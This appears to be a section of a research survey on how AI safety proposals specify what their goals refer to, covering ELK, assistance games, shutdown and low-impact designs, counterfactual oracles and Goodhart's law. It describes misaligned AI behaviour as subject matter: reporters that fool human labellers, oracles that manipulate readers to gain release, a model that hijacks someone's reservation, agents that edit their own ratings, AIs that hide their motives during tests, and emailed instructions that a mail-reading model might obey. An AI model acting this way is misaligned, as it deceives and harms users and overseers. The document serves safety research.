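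To show how this might fail, the report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with *Bayes nets*, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Training could then produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* computes the human's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault for a diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them.

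| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked screen | An obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

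The agreement in the first three rows follows from how the training cases are chosen and labelled. Call the true answer in a case t and the answer that people believe h. People supply the training labels, so the label is always h. The human simulator outputs h, so it always matches the label. The direct translator outputs t, which also matches the label throughout the training data because people label only cases in which they are right. Adding a case where t and h differ would favour the simulator, just as User2's mistakes about plastic strawberries favoured the wrong concept.

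The human simulator is only one of the wrong reporters that fit the training data. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes others that reason for themselves and can answer more questions than a human could, though fewer than the direct translator. It calls "human simulator" a poor name because the term suggests that the reporter wants to simulate somebody.

Even a perfect translator leaves out anything the human has no concept of. If a plan involves microscopic machines unknown to people, no variable in the human's model represents them. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to narrow, concrete questions may still be enough for safety, because the machines would do most of their harm through effects that people do have concepts for, such as illness or a missing diamond. People could ask about those effects.

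### Training strategies and their counterexamples

ARC studies such problems as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the strategy could produce a bad reporter. One plausible situation is enough to defeat a strategy, even if it is unlikely. Machine learning often generalises well where theory would allow it to fail, so ordinary training might produce the direct translator. ARC wants a method that doesn't depend on good generalisation, because one that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses human ability.

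One way to improve the labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the case wrong, so the training data now distinguish it from the direct translator.

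The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but applies them more thoroughly. It checks all 100 flaws, finds number 9 and gives the right answer. It fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does, until the AI finds an attack that uses physics no human understands.

The builder can try to extend human understanding with AI assistants. But training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor itself. In a more ambitious version, the builder searches for the changes to the human's model that would give the best predictions, and has people adopt them. As in Wentworth's dilemma, the best model might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people using it could no longer answer the question.

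A second strategy keeps the labels unchanged and penalises reporters for how they get their answers. The predictor computes the predicted video last, after computing what happens in the vault. The direct translator can read the facts about the diamond as soon as they are available, while the human simulator needs the video. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that goes into the values it reads.

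Suppose the predictor works in 100 stages and settles at stage 70 whether a thief takes the diamond. A reporter that answers at stage 70 beats one that waits until stage 100 for the video. But suppose the thief takes control of the camera at stage 40, before deciding whether to steal, and makes sure that it will keep showing a diamond whatever he does. From then on, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is there, but not that it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established either what is true or what people will believe can answer "yes" at stage 40. The two always agree in training cases, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy there and sometimes saves time. The penalty then favours a reporter that misses the theft.

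Other strategies have run into similar trouble. The last two in the table below come from a contest that ARC held in early 2022.

| Strategy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | The translator needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of a human | As the predictor's model grows, the translation can become more complicated, but the simulator stays the same size |
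| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense if it finds another |
| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | The simulator's answers reveal nothing beyond the video | A reporter can hide a code in its answers about things nobody can check, such as the far side of the moon |
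| Require similar answers in similar situations | The simulator changes its answer abruptly once a screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal earned a prize if it got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed, though new ones could still defeat it. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families by their counterexamples, and found that most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

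In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress towards a solution within a year, or at least to see clearly why the problem is hard. The contest produced useful counterexamples but no strategy that met ARC's standard. ARC's search for gliders in the Game of Life uses a different approach, which doesn't train a reporter on labelled answers. Other researchers have begun to test trained networks directly, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*.

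### Whether factual answers can be enough

Christiano and colleagues rejected strategies one at a time. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to their report, looks for a reason why a whole class of methods must fail. These methods learn from a limited set of easy cases, which people can label perfectly. They produce a reporter that is *conservative*, meaning it never says yes when the true answer is no, and *helpful*, meaning it says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

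Any such method seems to let designers train in repeated rounds. After the first round, they add the new cases where the reporter answered yes to the training data. These cases contain no errors, because the reporter is conservative. The designers then train a new predictor and a new reporter on the larger set, and repeat. If they keep finding suitable predictors, the process has no natural stopping point until it has answered every case correctly, including cases far stranger than anything people have considered.

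The post argues that this is too good to be true, because how a concept extends to strange cases depends on what people want it for. It gives the example of a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, the organisers could have classified this pilot in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to their goals. A diamond reporter is trained only on factual answers about diamonds. If the trained reporter extended "diamond" to strange cases as people would wish, it would have learned something about their values from data that never mentioned them. A reporter that stopped before the strange cases would seem to need similar knowledge to recognise where to stop.

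The post doesn't claim a proof, and its comments identify several weaknesses, one of which concerns the repeated rounds. Suppose the task is to decide whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple essays. A method could improve in every round by handling essays with one more blank space at the end than before. It would keep meeting the requirement without ever classifying a difficult essay. A reply on the post's behalf accepted this and suggested that the method might have to solve some percentage of the remaining cases in each round.

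Other commenters argued that repetition can't create information. Whatever the last round concludes must already follow from the original labels and the assumptions built into the method. No real method is certain of its answers, and if each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no errors, 100 rounds would all succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The reply was that designers could train several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and accept only the answers they agreed on. A critic then showed that reporters that are each 99% reliable are no more reliable together if they make the same mistakes. Cameras and microphones are subject to the same laws of physics, so their errors may not be independent.

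These objections damage the procedure, but the post presents it to show that the two guarantees lead to an absurd result, not as a recommendation. Pointing out that repetition adds nothing also doesn't settle the underlying question of how much we can infer about unfamiliar cases from the original labels.

A more serious objection is that the argument changes its subject. It begins with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, and sets ambiguous cases aside. But it then relies on the claim that no method could plausibly resolve cases in which the concept itself needs revising. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" to those, and the AI could choose only plans that get a clear yes. Keeping the diamond safe doesn't require deciding whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom is still the same diamond. Many cases are clear but too complicated for people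 to check, and ARC is mainly concerned with these.

The reply gave an example of a case that is hard to recognise as unusual. A surgical robot can turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. An owner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules asks only whether the dog will be healthy. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm, and neither would moving or rotating the dog. A reporter therefore needs information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds to treat mirroring as a special case only for dogs.

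This shows that a list of clear cases isn't enough to determine where the boundary lies. It is weaker evidence that factual answers can't be enough, because "Will the dog be able to eat?" is also a factual question, and an honest reporter would answer no, though the owner would have to think to ask it.

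## What each safety proposal needs the system to identify

Most safety proposals are meant to solve some problem other than reference, such as an agent that won't let anyone switch it off. They mention a person, an event or a harm, but usually don't specify how the system should identify it. One way to see how much depends on correct identification is to replace the intended referent with something close to it and work out what the system would do.

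### The human in an assistance game

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a robot that helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines it as a game between a human H and a robot R. Both get the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only H knows, and R learns about θ by watching what H does.

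In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ. H makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, H would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips to mean she strongly prefers them will make 90 more, worth 46.8, while 50 of each would be worth 50. So H does better to make one of each, and a robot that expects her to teach it will respond with 50 of each.

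The definition of the game includes a list of H's possible actions, so the robot always knows what H did. A real robot would see a desk with things on it and have to infer what she did. Suppose H strongly prefers staples (θ = 0.1) and makes two, but they fall on the floor, and a colleague leaves two paperclips on the desk. If the robot treats whatever is on the desk as H's action, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 9 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. The robot could also watch the right person but misread her movements, for example by treating a sneeze that scatters the staples as a decision to get rid of them.

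Later work extends the game in other directions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a building task in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change over time, and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) the two players take turns. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) covers games with several humans, who may have reasons to mislead the robot about what they want. All four papers take as given who the humans are and which events are their actions.

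A robot could try to work this out by searching for agents. *Discovering Agents* defines them as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that learns the ice is slippery will walk differently, but a rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The test is useful, though it isn't obvious how it applies to a spinal reflex. Before searching, the robot also has to divide the data into variables. As *unsupervised agent discovery* points out, a researcher who labels a column of numbers "player1_position" has already assumed that there is a player and that those numbers belong to it.

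### The operator in a world model

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 research programme, tries to find the human inside the AI's own model. It works roughly as follows:

1. The AI trains a world model to predict its observations.
2. An "Agentometer" and an operator-recognition program search that model for the operator's policy, the rule by which the operator chooses actions.
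3. A "Utiliscope" estimates which utility functions that policy is pursuing.
4. A search program picks the actions whose predicted results those utility functions rate highly.

The Utiliscope favours simple utility functions that the policy serves well. If K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for a utility function U, it gives U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does better than this one, judged by U)

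Suppose the world model contains a chess program and the operator, Maria's mother. In this invented example, the chess program's goal takes 100 bits to state, and one random policy in 2⁴⁰ beats the program, so the program's weight is 2⁴⁰⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰. The mother's goals take 1,000 bits, and one policy in 2⁶⁰ beats hers, so her weight is 2⁶⁰⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁴⁰. A search for the most goal-directed thing in the model would therefore choose the chess program, whose weight is 2⁸⁸⁰ times the mother's.

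The proposal lists chess bots, evolution and thermometers as things that might beat humans on this measure, along with simple but powerful "malign" agents whose goals the AI shouldn't copy. The operator-recognition program has to exclude them all, but nobody has specified that program. PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal that inspired this one, also looks for agents whose choices could have prevented the AI from existing. That would exclude a thermometer in another city but not the mother's employer, if the employer paid for the AI.

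### Being switched off, switched on or read

Other proposals need the system to identify an event. In a 2015 design, Soares and colleagues gave an agent one utility function for normal work and another, which rewards shutting down, for use after someone presses a button. A correction term makes up the difference in expected utility between the two. If the agent expects 10 from working and 0 from shutting down, it gets an extra 10 when someone presses the button, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

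The designers must still say what counts as a press of the button. If it is a voltage in a wire, a toddler leaning on the button counts, and an operator who shouts "stop" from across the room doesn't. They must also say what counts as shutting down. The household robot could switch off its own motors but leave a cleaning drone it had sent into Maria's bedroom running. *Corrigibility*, the wider aim that an agent should let its operators correct it, also requires the system to distinguish operators from other people, and manipulation from ordinary advice.

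Low-impact methods try to make an AI do its task without changing much else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI a utility of u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. For comparison, they need a world in which the AI never came on. The signal that switches it on, called X, therefore passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Designers describe the world by a long list of variables V, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change that the signal makes to the probability of any combination of values:

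R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein expect to need millions or billions of variables for a superintelligence. Unusually, they don't need each variable to refer to exactly the right thing. They would accept defining the stock exchange's closing numbers as the output of a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but this wouldn't matter as long as the comparison treated such worlds the same way whether or not the AI was on. The variables only have to be diverse enough that an AI couldn't gain much power without affecting at least one of them.

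The signal X must be defined much more carefully. If the gas blocks it, the designers will probably try again. The world "without" the AI would then contain an active AI a few minutes later, so the real AI could change a great deal and its world would still resemble that one. The AI's method of estimating probabilities must be defined with similar care. If the penalty uses the output of "that box over there", the AI could alter the box.

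Designers can get useful work from a low-impact AI by making exceptions to its impact penalty. Suppose the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they announce success, including worlds where the AI was off and a randomly chosen stock happened to do best. An AI whose goal was to bring about the announcement might force its owners to make it. Here the announcement only determines which worlds are compared, so identifying success imprecisely does much less harm.

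Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and assumes that Bob is off, in which case the laser would miss and her output would have a low impact. Bob does the same with the other coordinate, and together they hit the asteroid. This works only while neither can detect that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein consider having an AI learn a general concept of low impact from cases where the other AI is off, and then apply it when the other is on. But the AI could instead learn the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which also fits all those cases. They know of no easy way to exclude such artificial concepts.

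*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. The method doesn't need a list of harms, but its results depend heavily on which differences count as different states. Suppose a room contains a vase that nobody could mend and a speck of dust that nobody could return to its exact place. Each is either undisturbed or disturbed, so the room has four possible states. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, and so does moving the dust, so a measure that counts all states equally gives both actions the same penalty. If the designers leave the vase out of their description of the room, the agent can break it without penalty.

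An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It might still use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down without a reward, and people then read the answer.
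3. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to find out F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company made a profit of p if nobody saw the prediction and 0.7p + 0.6o if investors read it, where o is the predicted profit. For instance, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if investors read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones.

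Suppose the system treats "the answer doesn't appear on the screen" as meaning "nobody reads the answer", but investors see every erased answer in a leaked log. The oracle gets a perfect score if o = 0.7p + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75p. It would predict 10.5 for the same company, and the profit would be 10.5 because investors had read the prediction. A cleverer oracle would again have an incentive to write answers that manipulate people into releasing it.

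The event is easy to misidentify even without a leak. Suppose people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, which answers 6. They read that answer, the company makes 7.8, and the first oracle does best by predicting 7.8. It should have predicted what the company would make if nobody read either answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the agent's planning model, so they never have to happen in reality. The designers then need a planning model in which they can find and remove the effect of people reading the answer.

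### People and files in a mathematical universe

Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI has to identify people and their wishes, and to distinguish changes that count as "knowing more" from changes that replace the person with someone else. If it treated a smoker's habits as her wishes, it might conclude that she would still want to smoke if she knew more.

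Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, which requires the system to identify files instead of people. Someone receives a file of random data as a question and saves an answer file later, perhaps after a day. The AI's goal is defined by a formal calculation that, roughly, finds the question file in a mathematical description of the universe, replaces it with another question, and works out what the answer file would have contained. Repeating this with new questions would give the person far more than a day to work out what the AI should do. Nobody has to define "person", because the description of the universe already includes whoever wrote the answer.

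A random file makes a good landmark because the chance that 1,000 random bits match by accident at any given place is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Deliberate copies are a bigger worry. If the definition picks out a backup of the question file, replacing that copy doesn't change what the person reads, so the same answer comes back whatever the new question is. Copies inside another AI's simulations could be worse, because that AI could choose the answer. The definition also needs a rule for when a physical universe contains a particular file, because the same bits might be electric charges in one computer and magnetised spots in another.

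### Harm in a formal language

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that combine a model of the world, a formal specification of what is safe and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI's actions will satisfy the specification according to the model. The specification has to identify harm. For example, a specification that requires that nobody's heart stop would forbid some heart operations but permit a plan that puts everyone in a permanent coma, and a valid proof would not reveal either mistake.

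Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can prove much about what the parts of a learned world model mean. One strategy is to define objects in three-dimensional space exactly, then translate the AI's model into those terms. Byrnes thinks this is an unpromising start because many things people care about, such as honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and daytime, are hard to describe as objects with locations.

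Wentworth, whose research Byrnes had cited as an example of this strategy, replied that the things in his language needn't be in one place. Light readings from around a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the information they share. Another commenter defended the three-dimensional version. If designers can isolate a solar panel in the model, they can ask how much power it would produce under standard sunlight. Such a language also distinguishes happy people from pictures of happy people. The commenter conceded that honesty might be impossible to define precisely, and that this approach probably wouldn't count a person running as a computer program unless someone added that case by hand.

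Byrnes also considers building a large model that people can read, which already contains entries for concepts such as honesty and daytime, and matching it to the AI's model. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with gaps on both sides, and doesn't see how to get a rigorous proof from it. His one source of hope is translation without example translations, which Søgaard also cites, because it suggests to him that parts of two models with matching structure probably describe the same thing. These doubts apply mainly to proofs about general-purpose AI. For a machine with a narrow job, engineers may be able to list every relevant object and still have a useful guarantee.

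### Users and operators

Developers also write their specifications in ordinary language. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives different weight to instructions from Anthropic, from *operators*, who build products on the model, and from *users*, who talk to it. It tells the model to treat instructions in documents and search results as information about those sources, not as orders. The model also has to consider the interests of third parties, who may not appear in the conversation.

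These roles are easier to define than harm or happiness because developers can mark which channel each piece of text came through. But the channel doesn't prove who wrote the text. Someone who steals Maria's mother's password can type in the channel reserved for her. A stranger can also email her a request to forward her bank statements, and a model that reads her email might act on the request as if she had made it. The model needs to identify where each request came from, even when a stranger's request is worded exactly as hers would be.

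### Approaches meant to need less

If designers can't specify a referent, they may be able to do without one. (Methods such as quantilizers, which limit how hard a system optimises, instead try to make an imperfect pointer less dangerous.)

Imitation comes closest to working without explicit definitions, because recordings of a human carer can stand in for a definition of "cup". The designers still have to specify which part of a recording is the carer's action and which part is the scene she is reacting to. They also have to make sure the system keeps imitating human carers. A robot that learns to predict the next entry in a log of care work imitates carers at first. Once robots do some of the work, their actions go into the log too, and predicting the log is no longer the same as predicting what a human carer would do.

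In 2014, Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer rates actions rather than outcomes, so the agent doesn't need a goal about objects such as cups, but it does need to identify the overseer and the rating she would give. If it instead identifies the rating recorded in the database, it could raise that rating by describing its action misleadingly or by editing the database.

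Teaching such an agent by example raises what Byrnes calls the *first-person problem*. People can label videos in which Alice deceives Bob, but an AI that learns to dislike Alice's behaviour may not apply the lesson to itself. If people label the AI's own actions instead, the labels fit both "I said something dishonest" and "I got caught saying something dishonest". Designers therefore have to specify the AI itself as one of the referents.

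*Attainable utility preservation*, a proposal by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, even ones chosen at random. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking that action. None of these goals has to mention people or vases. But "do nothing" needs a definition. If it means cutting power to the motors, a robot holding hot tea over Maria's bed has a baseline in which it drops the tea. The formula also has to measure the right agent's abilities. Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second machine to act for it while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged.

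Language models that follow instructions seem to need the least, since they have learned from human text what people usually mean. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) writes that around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it couldn't tell that anyone cared about it. Google's Gemini model can tell this, but she now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn what the model has learned about people's wishes into its goal.

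Developers instead train models on human feedback, which can reward the wrong behavior. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user, judging only by what they can see, gives it a thumbs up. Asking the model what people want is a promising alternative, but the answers aren't yet consistent. One model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness were too costly to provide. Its answer was no when it also had to explain itself and yes when it didn't. Dragan's talk dates from October 2024, so newer models may do better on that question.

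### Whether one missing piece blocks them all

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a LessWrong post, makes an optimistic case that tools for understanding and editing an AI's world model would be enough to make many safety approaches possible, even if the AI's plans and values remained opaque. Designers could search the world model for a concept of human values, of corrigibility or of doing what the speaker means, and use it as the AI's target. The tools would also solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. To avoid inheriting goals the AI had already formed, designers could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top of it.

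This plan needs a world model that keeps its knowledge in one place and in a consistent format. The post itself gives contrary evidence from an experiment on editing facts inside language models. After researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. The post predicts that more capable systems will have a more unified model.

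Most of the proposals would still have gaps even if the tools worked. In the table, we assume that a system can reliably identify everything in the second column.

| Proposal | What the system can now identify | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The human and her choices | A way to train a network to reason as the game assumes |
| Shutdown button | Presses, operators and shutdown | A reason for the agent to keep the button working |
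| Low impact | Whether the AI is on, and the variables that matter | A safe value for μ, and a penalty that catches every large change |
| Counterfactual oracle | Whether anyone reads the answer | Answers to questions that nobody can score automatically |
| Extrapolated volition | People and their wishes | A way to extrapolate and combine the wishes |
| Question-answer interval | The two files | A way to approximate the calculation, and a person whose answers lead to a good goal |
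| *Finding Goals in the World Model* | The operator | Protection against learned components with goals of their own |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Harm | An accurate world model and proofs that are practical to find |
| Written constitution | Who is speaking, and who is affected | Training that makes the model comply |
| Instruction-following | What the speaker means | Confidence that the model will obey in situations nobody can test |

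The counterfactual oracle would be closest to finished, at least in theory. Its designers control the erasures, and the reward rule needs little else for a question with a measurable answer, as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system. But its uses are narrow because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Asking it whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if people test the treatment when they haven't seen its answer.

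Soares and colleagues recognised in 2015 that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build one into the machines it makes. Identifying the button perfectly doesn't solve this. The problem with the low-impact proposal is partly in its formula. Suppose the chosen variables would take one of a billion equally likely combinations without the AI, and one of a billion completely different combinations with it. No probability changes by more than one in a billion, so R is tiny even though the AI has completely changed the outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other measures could work. They also warn that as designers lower μ, the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between.

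The most common gap is between identifying a referent and getting a trained system to act on it. After writing *Finding Goals in the World Model*, one of its authors came to see this kind of failure, in which learned parts of the system pursue their own goals, as the main problem with the approach. He still thought the key difficulty in implementing it was identifying agents, or even individual computations, in the world model. An assistance game has a similar gap, because training only checks a network's behaviour on the training examples. Many networks could behave correctly on those examples, but only some would keep trying to find out what the human wants.

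The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what it would take for an advanced AI to follow instructions safely. He thinks writing the instructions may be comparatively easy, since sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would obviously violate most reasonable ones. In his view, the most fundamental problem is that people can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize control to see whether it would refuse. They have to infer this from safer tests, even though the AI may be hiding its motives and its internal workings are hard to read. A perfect definition of "take over the world" wouldn't solve this problem. Being able to see which concepts guide the AI's choices would help a good deal, but that takes more than a way to specify what its instructions refer to.

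Wentworth could answer that some of these gaps are still part of the pointers problem, because training needs a signal that picks out the right thing. On his broad definition, the problem covers much of the last column for the trained systems in the table. On the narrower definition, a general method for specifying referents would remove an assumption from every proposal here but complete almost none of them. Some referents might not need a general method, because engineers can build and physically protect a wire, button or erasure switch, though they can't do this with honesty.

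In an August 2026 survey, Gunnar Zarncke, who works on alignment, matched research programmes to a list of open problems. He found little evidence of work on four of them, including extrapolated volition and what he calls "value referents". By this he means who or what values apply to, and whether the answer stays the same when a being is made of something different or an AI represents it differently. One example is whether a digital copy of Maria counts as Maria. He lists the pointers problem separately, under value learning, so his findings on value referents don't show that researchers neglect pointers in general.

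Zarncke offers several possible explanations for the gaps, including real neglect, problems that no longer matter, differences in terminology and his own errors. He compiled the survey alone, with help from language models. A reader who checked some of the accompanying formal proofs found they established very little, and Zarncke accepted most of the criticism. He revised the table later that month and no longer treats extrapolated volition as a separate way around the other problems.

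## How much error in a specification can be tolerated

A concept can have unclear boundaries and still refer to a definite pattern in the world. People disagree about whether a log or a sprouted acorn is a tree, but they agree that the oak in the garden is one. A robot told to plant trees can therefore succeed by planting oaks, without knowing whether a log is a tree.

An error is more serious if the robot's tree detector accepts green-painted poles, which are clearly not trees, because a robot that searches for the easiest way to satisfy the detector will put up poles. Cases where it's unclear whether something is a tree can cause the same problem. If the detector counts a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag as a tree, the robot can fill a warehouse with bags. Vagueness is harmless if people would accept the result whichever way the system decides the unclear cases, or if the system has no reason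 to seek those cases out.

Many approximations are good enough in practice. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that many of the tasks on which machine learning had progressed most had good-enough proxies. For example, "predict the next word" was a powerful, though imperfect, proxy for "give a sensible response". They expected specification problems to do little major harm as long as systems had simple, narrow jobs. A system that searches through a great many plans is much more likely to find one that satisfies the proxy but not the intended goal.

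### A checker that is 99.9% accurate

Suppose a system generates a million plans for a difficult task, and 100 of them would succeed. A checker passes all 100, but it also wrongly passes 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 plans. If the system picks at random from the roughly 1,100 plans that pass, it picks one that would fail about 91% of the time.

The same checker would work very well for a human adviser who suggests ten plans, five of them good, because the adviser has already filtered out most of the bad ones. On average it would wrongly pass 0.005 plans, so about 99.9% of the plans it accepted would succeed. In the million plans, failures outnumber successes by about 10,000 to one, so the checker would have to pass no more than one failing plan in 10,000 for at least half of the accepted plans to succeed. If the system searched ten million plans without finding any more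 good ones, about 99% of the accepted plans would fail.

A second checker helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it also passes 0.1% of failing plans, only about one of the 1,000 failures gets past both, and 99% of the accepted plans succeed. But if both checkers wrongly accept the same failing plans, all 1,000 still get through.

Picking at random from the accepted plans may make the checker look better than it is. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan could do better or worse, depending on whether the top scores go to plans that succeed or to plans that only appear to.

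### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, following Manheim and Garrabrant.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. If quality and noise are independent and vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 above average is on average only 2 above average in quality. The coach still gets better players by picking higher scores. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest kind to beat, because the coach can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount each score.

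In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Maria prefers hot tea to lukewarm tea, but a robot that keeps raising the temperature will scald her. This is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's ratings. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

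In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy, as when a robot holds a photograph of Maria up to the camera. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cautions that its measurements don't cover this case, because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to attempt it.

Regressional and causal errors mostly waste effort. Extremal and adversarial errors are worse because, with them, a harder search can do more damage than no search at all.

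### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when a robot's goal omits some of what a person values. They describe the world with L attributes, and the person wants more of each. The robot's goal includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

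Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

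| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Goal's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps the designers at first, then undoes the gain, and finally leaves them worse off than when they started. Gaining the last 1% of the score lowers their utility by almost two points.

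Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in worlds of this general kind, any fixed goal that omits an attribute eventually makes the person as badly off as one likes. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The goal never changes, and the robot keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.
- Lowering one attribute always frees resources for others.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough for this, given some technical conditions.
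- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The website's losses stop at 14.14 because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the losses would continue past that point.

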